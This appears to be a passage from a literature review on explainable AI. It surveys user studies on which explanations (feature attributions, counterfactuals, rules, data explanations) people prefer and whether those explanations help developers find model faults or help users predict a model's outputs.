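Much of the early evidence comes from context-aware applications, which act on sensor data without asking the user. For example, a phone might silence itself during meetings. In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Lim and Dey showed people scenarios about four such applications. They first collected people's questions, then tested in a second experiment which kinds of information people wanted and whether getting it would satisfy them.

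Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested four kinds of question in another paper from the same year, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. More than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour and then took a test of how well they understood it. Some saw the examples without an explanation, while the others also got answers to one of these questions:

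- Why did the system do this?
- Why didn't it do something else?
- How could someone get it to do something else?
- What would it do if the inputs were different?

The "why" answers improved understanding and trust. People who got "why not" answers understood the system less well than those who got "why" answers, but still performed adequately. The "how to" and "what if" answers brought no comparable benefit. However, the test measured only how much each answer taught people about the system. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan may still be better off with a "how to" answer, even if a "why" answer would teach them more about the model.

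Liao, Gruen and Miller built on this work for their 2020 question bank. They drafted questions that existing explanation methods could answer, then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists working on 16 AI products, who added questions from their own experience. The bank's questions, about 50 in all, cover the four kinds above as well as the training data, the output, the model's accuracy, how the model works overall and what would keep a prediction the same.

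The question bank's mapping from questions to explanation types is based on what each method computes. This reasoning is sound, but nobody in the study had to use an explanation to answer a question, and designers may not know everything their users want to ask.

### What people choose when they can compare

For *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 people with no technical background in AI for about an hour each. Participants imagined using AI to estimate the price of their house, predict their risk of diabetes or prepare for an exam on birds, or imagined deciding whether to buy a self-driving car. For each goal, such as checking for bias or improving the predicted outcome, they picked and ranked cards showing 12 forms of explanation. These included feature attributions, counterfactual examples, rules and similar cases, as well as background facts such as the model's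 accuracy.

Participants chose feature attributions more than half the time for eight of the 11 goals, whereas counterfactuals and rules suited only a few goals. When a prediction concerned their own house or health, participants valued counterfactuals as direct advice on how to improve it, and they ignored explanations built on features they couldn't control. In the bird task, counterfactuals helped them see how two similar species differ.

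Participants also differed in which foil they wanted the prediction compared with. Someone who disagreed with the model wanted to know why it hadn't made the prediction they expected. Someone with a high risk of diabetes wanted a comparison with a lower risk, and someone learning about birds wanted a comparison with the species they were most likely to confuse with the correct one.

An explanation of a single prediction couldn't meet every need. To decide how far to trust a model, participants asked how accurate it was, how much data it was trained on and whether outside experts had endorsed it. To judge the car's safety, they wanted test results, especially from extreme conditions. Some saw no reason to read an explanation when the model agreed with them.

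These choices show what appeals to people after a five-minute tutorial. Two participants couldn't tell a counterfactual from an attribution, because both highlighted features. Participants also didn't have to use the cards they chose.

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked people to choose between a counterfactual and a ranked list of features. Some lists included only features that contributed to the decision, while others also included features that counted against it. In the first study, 216 people judged explanations of targeted adverts and refused loans. In the second, 960 people judged explanations of decisions to grant or refuse loans.

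For adverts, people preferred one-sided lists to both two-sided lists and counterfactuals. This fairly directly supports the 2016 claim that some users care only about positive evidence, although it doesn't show that a one-sided list serves them better. For loans, people had no clear preference between the two kinds of list. When the lender had granted the loan, they preferred either kind to a counterfactual, which makes sense because the counterfactual only describes how the applicant could have been refused. When the lender had refused the loan, counterfactuals did about as well as the lists, but not significantly better. Participants chose for fictional customers, so people who have been refused a loan themselves might feel differently.

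The evidence linking users' questions to types of explanation is therefore uneven. The 2009 experiment tested some of these links, but its explanations stated conditions that the system had or hadn't met, so they resembled sufficient reasons more than attributions.

| Question | Explanation type | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | feature attribution or sufficient reason | tested in 2009, with the best understanding; attributions also popular with lay people |
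| Why not another output? | contrastive attribution or counterfactual | tested in 2009, with less understanding than "why" |
| What if the input were different? | the model's output for a changed input, or a chart of one feature's effect | tested in 2009, with no comparable benefit; lay people liked the charts |
| How could I get a different output? | counterfactual | tested in 2009, with no comparable benefit; preferences mixed |
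| What would keep the output the same? | sufficient reason | proposed only |
| How does the model work overall? | rules, a tree or global feature importance | proposed; lay people liked short rules, but seven of 32 found trees hard to interpret |
| How accurate is the model, and for whom? | test results, overall and by group | lay people asked for them |

### Role, traits or task

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues found more support for matching explanations to tasks than for assigning one type to each kind of person, such as attributions to developers and counterfactuals to applicants. They surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 members of the public with investments. Both groups rated how much 12 qualities of an explanation would matter for different tasks.

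The ratings depended on the task. Completeness, for example, averaged 3.34 out of 5 for using a model to help make a decision but 4.28 for auditing one. Actionability, which here means that an explanation helps people decide what to do next, averaged 3.97 for decision-making but 3.34 for auditing. Experts and investors didn't differ significantly in how their ratings changed with the task. Among the experts, the model's purpose (investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending) also made no significant difference.

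The survey had about seven experts for each application, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Even if experts and investors agree about what a task requires, they may not be able to use the same explanation. The investors cared more about explanations tailored to their needs and preferences, such as the level of detail or style of language (3.88 against 3.14). A person's background may therefore matter more for how to present an explanation than for which question it should answer.

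Ramon and colleagues' results also suggest that a user's role is a poor guide to what they want to know. A loan applicant has the same role whether the lender grants or refuses the loan, but counterfactuals were unpopular only after a loan was granted.

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, examined situations and personal traits together. They and their co-authors wanted to test a common view that good explanations are contrastive and selective, meaning that they compare the outcome with an alternative and mention only a few causes. Each of 698 people in the United States read about one decision and ranked six explanations of it:

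- a complete list of the causes
- a counterfactual
- a comparison with somebody who got the opposite outcome
- a comparison with the person's own past, when the outcome was different
- a brief comparison with somebody who got the same outcome
- a thorough comparison with somebody who got the same outcome

Overall, people rated the complete list highest on every measure, including understandability, usefulness and trust. For the refused loan, however, the most popular explanations were the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant. When a driving app predicted a delay, people rated a comparison with a normal journey about as highly as the complete list. The complete list was also longer than most of the other explanations, so its popularity may be due as much to the amount of information as to the lack of a comparison.

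Traits had some effect. For example, people with more education found the complete list easier to understand. But the reported links between traits and people's approach to decisions and explanations were weak, with most standardised coefficients around 0.1, where 0 means no relationship. Ramon and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking more strongly preferred specific details to general categories in loan explanations. These people also liked counterfactuals less in one scenario, where the lender had granted a small loan. These effects are too weak to justify giving applicants a personality test before explaining a refusal.

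The comments that Ahn and Alikhani collected are a reason not to rely on people's preferences between explanations. Some people favoured explanations that mentioned factors they already believed in, such as income. Another 32 considered demographic features, such as age and gender, useless or irrelevant to the decision. If a model uses age, people may prefer an explanation because it leaves age out, even though an applicant would want to challenge the use of age.

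Even people who want the same type of explanation may need different versions of it. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou, 2025) distinguishes three uses of counterfactuals. An applicant who wants advice needs changes that are plausible and actionable. A developer studying the model's behaviour needs plausible changes, including some that aren't actionable. Showing only actionable changes would hide bias, as it would have hidden the role of race in the law-student example. For a security engineer, the changes don't have to be plausible or actionable, because blank fields, invalid values and tiny, meaningless changes may be what breaks the model.

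In their example, a refused applicant would have been accepted if they earned $10,000 more, or if they earned $1,000 more and had a different gender. A developer could infer from this pair of counterfactuals that the model requires $9,000 less income from people of the other gender. The argument is conceptual and includes no data from users, but it again supports choosing explanations by the user's task rather than their role. The same engineer might check a model for bias one day and for security flaws the next, and would need a different search for counterfactuals each time.

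### Letting users ask

If needs depend on the task, a system can't infer them from a user's job title, but it can let users ask questions. Slack, Krishna and colleagues built TalkToModel (2023), which answers questions about a model in ordinary language. A language model translates each question into a command, such as one to compute an attribution or find a counterfactual. The system runs the command and replies in text.

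TalkToModel generates several candidate attributions and picks the most faithful, much as the 2016 position paper suggested. It doesn't have to compare attributions with counterfactuals for faithfulness, because the user's question determines which type of explanation to give. In an evaluation with a disease-prediction model, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel over a point-and-click dashboard, and 85% of machine-learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use.

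Explanations that are easier to use may lead people to rely too much on a model. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard. People who used the assistant understood the model better and trusted it more. But people over-relied on the model with both interfaces, and more so when a large language model ran the conversation.

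A conversation also works only if people know what to ask. Applicant B, who has no clean repayment history, no income and no guarantor, might ask for the main reason for the refusal, be told "your repayment history", and never ask whether a clean history would be enough.

### Pairing explanations

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations that correct each other's likely misreadings. In its example, an attribution shows a patient that cholesterol contributes most to their predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering their cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that the prediction would change if they lowered their blood pressure and exercised more. The counterfactual alone might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but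 the attribution shows that cholesterol contributes more.

The same pair of explanations would work for applicant B. The counterfactual shows that B needs a clean repayment history and either an income or a guarantor. The attribution shows that repayment history carries more weight than either of the other two factors, which B couldn't tell from the counterfactual.

Xuan and colleagues want the second explanation to add something new, perhaps at a different level of detail, while sharing enough with the first for people to connect them. They express the gain from adding explanation Y to explanation X as

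IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that Y shares with X. The largest possible gain isn't the goal, because two explanations with nothing in common would be hard to combine. The paper suggests measuring H by things like length and the number of features, but it gives no procedure for measuring the overlap, so the formula is more of a guide than a calculation.

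Based on these criteria, Xuan and colleagues advise against pairing rules with counterfactuals because the two overlap too much. That seems too strict. Somebody who knew all of B's sufficient reasons could work out which features to change, but B would probably receive only one. B couldn't learn from "The model refuses everybody without a clean history" that an income or a guarantor is also necessary, so adding a counterfactual would help. They have left user studies to future work, including tests of whether a pair works better than a simple warning about what an explanation leaves out.

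### Giving users control

Users could also control how a system generates its explanations. Some earlier experiments found that interactive explanations improved understanding, but the interactive versions often let people uncover more information than the static ones. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), tried to separate the effect of control from that of extra information.

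Sixty-four students, mostly new to explainable AI, had half an hour to study a model with five features, labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the output. Every student could choose from the same ten inputs and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. One group used fixed settings for the counterfactual search. For a second group, the system randomly varied how readily the search changed each feature and sometimes excluded features. The third group controlled these settings with sliders. Afterwards, the students had to identify the features that mattered, predict outputs for new inputs and say which change would reverse an output.

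| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand (higher is worse) | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they scored no better on the test. They also found the task more demanding and frustrating, and felt they understood the model less. The comparison may even have favoured them slightly, because the sliders could produce counterfactuals that the fixed settings rarely would. But the model was simple and scores were high in every group, which left little room for improvement, and the study may have been too small to detect a small benefit.

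*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a game in which players had to find a healthy diet for an imaginary creature. Counterfactuals from UFCE, a method that uses players' feedback, improved performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust. Players also relied more on its suggestions than on those from DiCE, another counterfactual method. But DiCE took input from players too, and the control group got no explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether players' feedback caused these effects. Only 70 of the 101 participants completed the experiment successfully.

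Control might be more useful when people have information that the system lacks. The students in the laboratory had no reason to prefer changing feature A to changing feature B, because the letters meant nothing to them. A loan applicant, by contrast, may know that a relative would act as guarantor but that they can't get a steady income this year. For that applicant, a single setting that rules out changes to income could be more useful than a slider for every feature.

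## Which explanations help developers find faults?

A developer with a faulty model has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause and fix it. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another. For example, a heatmap of a photograph may lead a developer to suspect that the model relies on the background, without showing whether the fault lies in the training images, the labels or the code.

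### When negative evidence should help

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that negative evidence (features that count against a prediction) might be useful in debugging. Suppose a lender's model adds up points and approves everyone whose total is above zero. In the training data, people who applied on an old paper form happened to default more often, so the model subtracts 4 points for the form. Applicants C and D would both repay their loans.

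| Applicant | Clean history | Income | Paper form | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | +2 | +1 | −4 | −1 | refuse |
| D | +2 | +3 | −4 | +1 | approve |

C's refusal is a mistake, and its cause is in the evidence for refusal. The evidence against refusal is C's history and income, which the model handled sensibly. D's approval is correct, so the output doesn't reveal a fault, and a list of the evidence for approval would leave out the form. Negative evidence should therefore be most useful for finding faults behind correct predictions. A developer who starts from a mistake mainly needs the evidence for the wrong output.

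None of the debugging studies below compared developers who saw the negative evidence with developers who didn't, so they don't test the 2016 claim directly.

### Wolves, snow and message headers

The LIME paper reports an influential experiment that supports using explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

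In a test of LIME, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of the predictions.

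| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The changes are large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow anyway, as 12 already had. The fault was also easy to recognise, since everybody knows that snow isn't part of a wolf.

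Another experiment in the paper used an existing fault in a well-known dataset. A classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on test messages, but it relied partly on irrelevant words. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Another version, trained without many of the irrelevant words, was less accurate on the test messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who relied on test accuracy would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

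Ribeiro and colleagues asked people without expertise in machine learning which of two classifiers would work better in the real world. Each person saw explanations of six messages, with up to six words per explanation. Some groups saw words chosen by LIME, and others saw words chosen by a "greedy" search, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. Each group had 100 people. Most people chose the better classifier with either kind of explanation, but the LIME groups chose it more often.

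The greedy search resembles a search for a counterfactual, so this is close to a comparison of two explanation types on the same faulty model. But the comparison isn't quite fair to counterfactuals. The search stopped at the word limit even if the prediction hadn't changed, so some of its lists may not have been counterfactuals.

The choice of messages also mattered, because a developer with good explanations can still miss a fault by looking at the wrong predictions. One method picked messages at random, while the other scored each word's importance as the square root of its total absolute weight across all messages, then repeatedly picked the message that added the most importance from words not yet covered. People chose the better classifier more often with the second method, probably because they saw more of the words the model relied on.

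### Four kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers. They applied 15 attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, and checked whether the maps revealed each fault. In a separate study, they asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw a model's predictions for several dog breeds and the attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

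| Fault | Attribution maps | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading backgrounds in the training images | mostly gave importance to the background | unsure |
| Wrong labels on some training images | nearly the same as with correct labels | rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Weights accidentally reset to their starting values | hardly changed for several methods | rejected the model because of its predictions |
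| Inputs unlike the training images | often looked like maps from a suitable model | rejected the model because of its predictions |

For the background fault, the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained model was 97% accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone, so it had learned to rely on them. The attribution maps reflected this, but with one method, Integrated Gradients, testers gave the faulty model the same median rating as a sound model, 3. With the other two methods, the median was 2 for the faulty model and 4 for the sound one. Most testers said that the faulty model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

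Attributions were poor at finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the attribution map for a mislabelled image with the map from a model trained with the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. This makes sense because an attribution shows which pixels affect the output, and a wrong label can leave that almost unchanged. Comparing the label with the image is a more direct check.

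Researchers tested explanation methods by resetting a network's weights layer by layer, starting at the top, which erased what each layer had learned. Guided Backpropagation, which changes how a gradient passes back through the network, produced almost the same map even after the higher layers had been reset. Several related methods did too. Such a map can't help a developer find a fault in those layers.

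Testers noticed three of the four faults mainly because the model named the wrong breeds. This suggests looking at a model's mistakes before its attributions, at least for developers who can recognise the mistakes. People who can't read an X-ray couldn't recognise a model's mistakes on one, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the result might not apply to unfamiliar tasks. The plain gradient maps also used absolute values, so testers couldn't have used them to distinguish evidence for a breed from evidence against it.

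### Cues that nobody suspects

The background fault is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. A developer who already suspects a particular cue knows where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the developer doesn't suspect one.

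They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model relied on the cue, they calculated a spurious score:

P( f(x with the cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here f is the model, x is an image without the cue, and j is the class that had the cue in training. The score is the probability that adding the cue changes the prediction to j. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 and sound if its scores for all cues were below 0.1.

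Researchers tested feature attributions, concept explanations and training-example explanations. Concept explanations measure how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as "hospital tag". Training-example explanations rank the training images by their influence on a prediction.

When the cue was known and visible, attributions and concept explanations could detect it. Both had trouble with the blurred background. An attribution can show that the background matters but not that its blurriness matters, much as LIME can't show that a photograph is sepia-toned. Attributions also gave false alarms by highlighting the hospital tag for sound models that ignored it. Concept explanations were less prone to this.

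An unknown cue is harder to find with any of the three types of explanation. A developer can't test for a concept they haven't thought of, and to use attributions or training examples they have to choose an image that contains the cue. To simulate a developer who doesn't choose such an image, the researchers compared the faulty and sound models' attributions for images without the cue. They concluded that the attributions wouldn't reveal the tag, but their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps of hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. A developer usually has only one model, though, and couldn't make this comparison.

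The paper's user study is more informative. It asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Some had a warning about possible spurious cues and some didn't. These are the median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
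| Attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people with both a warning and concept explanations rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations is effective without a warning. That is true if "effective" means that people reject the model, but attributions and concepts lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. A developer who becomes unsure may investigate further and find the fault. Training examples lowered the sound model's rating as well, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

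*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a developer has to notice it.

### Changing the input

The spurious score is itself a counterfactual test, since it measures whether adding a tag changes the prediction. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a tag can run the same test with a few edited images and doesn't need an attribution map. The test also avoids the false alarms that attributions gave, because adding a tag has little effect on a model that doesn't use tags. The edit must not hide other relevant parts of the image, since a tag that covers part of a bone might change the prediction by hiding the bone.

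In the lender's points model, changing C's paper form to an online one raises the total from −1 to +3 and turns the refusal into an approval. The same change raises D's total from +1 to +5, but the output is "approve" both times. A developer who checks only the output would find the fault when testing C's application but miss it when testing D's, so it is better to compare the scores as well.

These tests are good for confirming a suspicion, but somebody has to have one first. An automatic search for counterfactuals might supply it. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes visual counterfactuals as images altered to get a different prediction, with the aim of identifying features that cause the model's decision. If the altered X-ray has a new mark in one corner, the developer has something to investigate. Similarly, the search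 for law students' counterfactuals changed their race, although nobody had asked it to test for racial bias. But a search can also find some other change first, and then the developer learns nothing about the fault.

There is less evidence about whether people find faults faster this way. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp and Sadeghi, 2025) compared counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations of rule-based smart homes. The 17 participants preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to resolve a problem, and causal explanations when they were short of time. This fits the idea that counterfactuals help with repairs, but it was a small study of preferences, and a rule in a smart home is much easier to find and change than a fault in a trained model.

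### Data scientists and their tools

Planted faults let researchers check whether people are right, but these faults may differ from the ones developers meet in practice. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such tests might not transfer to the real world. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tried to make the faults more realistic by first asking six data scientists what usually goes wrong in their work.

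They then gave 11 other data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with six common problems built into the data or the questions. Each participant used either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can read without a separate explanation method. Participants got credit for a problem if they expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

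| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data was from 1994 and might be out of date | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty mistakes were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages had been replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features contained the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

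On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The ages replaced with 38 all belonged to high earners, so the charts had a spike at that age. The spike exposed the fault, but one participant took it as a fact about income, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and then deciding that it made sense.

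Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly affect whether they thought it was ready to use. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready. Some participants trusted the charts partly because the tools were popular and publicly available.

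People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and found them less demanding. When the charts were wrong, GAM users were also more sceptical of the model. This is some support for readable models, although the tools differed in their charts as well as their methods. Both studies show that data scientists over-trust explanations, but neither had a group without a tool, so they don't show whether data scientists would have found more faults by inspecting the data alone.

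### Repairing the model

People can remove misleading features once they know which ones they are. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with the worse of their two religion classifiers. Ten people without expertise in machine learning each read LIME explanations of ten messages and marked words for deletion, and the researchers trained a new classifier for each person. Five new people then worked on each of these ten classifiers, and another five on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers.

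When the system chose messages to cover the important words, the three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total and removed about 200 words. Accuracy on the religious web pages improved, although the participants had never seen those pages. Of the 200 words, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the users, so they largely agreed about what was irrelevant. People need only ordinary knowledge to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but they might agree less readily about the features of a medical model.

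*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that let people correct the explanation itself. EluciDebug sorted messages into "hockey" and "baseball". It showed the words that supported each topic in different colours, with larger letters for stronger evidence, and a chart of how many messages were in each folder. Users could add or remove words and drag a bar to change a word's weight. The program started with only ten words because users in an earlier study, *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011), had struggled to work out which features to adjust.

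Dragging a bar changes how common the model takes a word to be in one topic:

P(word | topic) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the topic's training messages, and p is an extra number of imaginary occurrences, normally 1. The sums cover all the words in the model. Suppose the model has ten words, which occur 30 times in total in the hockey messages, and "canadian" accounts for 3 of those occurrences. Its probability is (1 + 3) / (10 + 30) = 0.10. If the user raises p for "canadian" to 5, its probability becomes (5 + 3) / (14 + 30) = 0.18. If its probability in baseball messages is 0.05, the change takes it from twice as common in hockey messages as in baseball messages to 3.6 times as common, so it counts more strongly for hockey.

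In the experiment, 40 people used EluciDebug for half an hour, while 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Both versions began with ten labelled messages.

| Average result | With explanations and word editing | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score with all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
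| Understanding of the model (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with explanations understood the model better and improved it more with each action. But the people who only labelled messages got the best classifier once it could use every word, because they had labelled almost four times as many examples. Where labels are easy to collect, gathering more of them may therefore be a better way to fix the model than explaining and editing features. EluciDebug's advantage is clearer when there are few examples or when someone wants to control exactly what the model does.

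The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the evidence from the effect of editing it, because one group could do both and the other could do neither. It also can't settle the claim about negative evidence, because everyone who got explanations saw the words for both topics. People didn't understand everything in the explanation, either. They scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about how folder size affected predictions, although the program showed this in a chart.

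Some faults are easier to see in the training data than in the model. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people, mostly nurses or trainees and all with experience of treating diabetes patients, to improve a model that predicts the disease. The training data had suspicious zeros, extreme values and too few patients from one class. One group saw explanations of the data, such as the distribution of each measurement and warnings about data quality. Another saw explanations of the model (SHAP importance scores and decision rules), and a third saw both. Everyone had 15 minutes to exclude features, filter patients or apply automatic corrections.

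The group with both kinds of explanation achieved significantly higher accuracy than either of the others, and 16 of its 18 members improved the model. They also found the task more demanding. The difference between data and model explanations was not significant. The paper reports that 59.25% of the data group improved the model, compared with 40% of the model group, but these percentages match the group sizes only if the labels have been swapped, so they are weak evidence that data explanations are better.

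Even the combined version's advantage may not come from finding faults. Participants could see the model's accuracy after every change and had to keep the most accurate version, so they could also have reached a good result by trial and error. Interviews with 30 other healthcare workers give a better idea of what each type of explanation contributed. Sixteen said that explanations of the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. They already knew that glucose matters in diabetes, so a high importance score for glucose didn't help them decide what to change. They could learn something new from the data explanations, such as which measurements contained impossible values.

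## Which explanations help people understand and predict a model?

The healthcare workers who improved the diabetes model may have done so by trial and error, without understanding it. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether an explanation improves understanding. Some researchers ask people how well they feel they understand the model. Others test whether people interpret the explanation correctly, or ask them to predict the model's output, which is called simulation.

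These measures can give different results. Applicant B may feel that the Shapley values make sense of the refusal and correctly name repayment history as the feature with the largest value, yet wrongly predict that a clean history alone would lead to approval.

### Early simulation tests

In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they predict what the model would output if a feature were different, or look for a change that would alter the output.

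Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both kinds of test to compare five explanation methods on text and tabular data: LIME, Anchor (which gives rules), Decision Boundary, a prototype model (which gives typical examples) and a combination of the other four. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people simulate classifiers of tabular data, and the prototype model helped with counterfactual simulation. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped them, so a study that collects only ratings can't show which type of explanation improves understanding.

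### Counterfactuals and causes

A counterfactual should help people predict a model's output because it gives them an input on the other side of the model's decision boundary. Warren, Keane and Byrne tested this in *Features of Explainability* (2022) with a simulated app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had a full stomach.

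The 127 participants predicted the app's output for 40 drinkers. After each prediction they saw the right answer with one of three kinds of sentence, depending on their group:

- a counterfactual, such as "with 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit"
- a cause, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"
- a description, such as "John is over the limit"

They then made 40 more predictions without any feedback.

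| Average result | Counterfactual | Cause | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both rounds | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (total rating) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust in the app (total rating) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Only the group given counterfactuals predicted significantly better than the group given descriptions, with about two more correct answers in every 40. The group given causes scored between the two and didn't differ significantly from either. Counterfactuals had a much clearer lead over causes in satisfaction and trust ratings, so someone who looked only at those ratings would overestimate how much more people learn from counterfactuals.

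Even the small benefit may come from extra information rather than from the counterfactual form. The causal sentence only repeats a number already on the screen, whereas the counterfactual adds a new number and its result. A causal sentence that included the threshold ("4 units is over the limit for John, and 3 is not") might have worked just as well.

Between the two rounds, all three groups improved on gender and stomach fullness but not on units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of values a feature can take matters. Gender had two in the experiment, while drinking time had 60. If so, people may learn more from a counterfactual about a clean repayment history than from one about an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

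### Single points and ranges

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature instead of a single value. Röber and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps. They randomly assigned 236 people to receive no explanation, feature importance scores from SHAP, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed what would have lowered the model's estimate of a house's price by 50,000. Everyone then went through three tasks:

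1. For 20 houses, participants saw the house's features, the AI's price and any explanation, and estimated the true price. They then learned the true price.
2. For 20 more houses, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the AI's price. They then learned both and saw any explanation.
3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. Better estimates improved their chance of winning a gift card. Half of these houses had three of their ten features hidden.

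| Compared with no explanation | Feature importance | Single points | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the true price with the AI's help | no significant difference | no significant difference | better |
| Predicting the AI's price | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Choosing the AI, all features visible | no significant difference | no significant difference | more often |
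| Choosing the AI, some features hidden | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The paper concludes that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanation types, but its tests don't support this, since it reports no significant differences between the types. In the first task, intervals reduced the error by 0.164 on a standardised scale compared with the control group, single points by 0.123 and feature importance by 0.097. Only the reduction for intervals was significant, though single points came close (p = 0.079). This doesn't show that intervals work better than single points, and the gap between the two was only 0.041.

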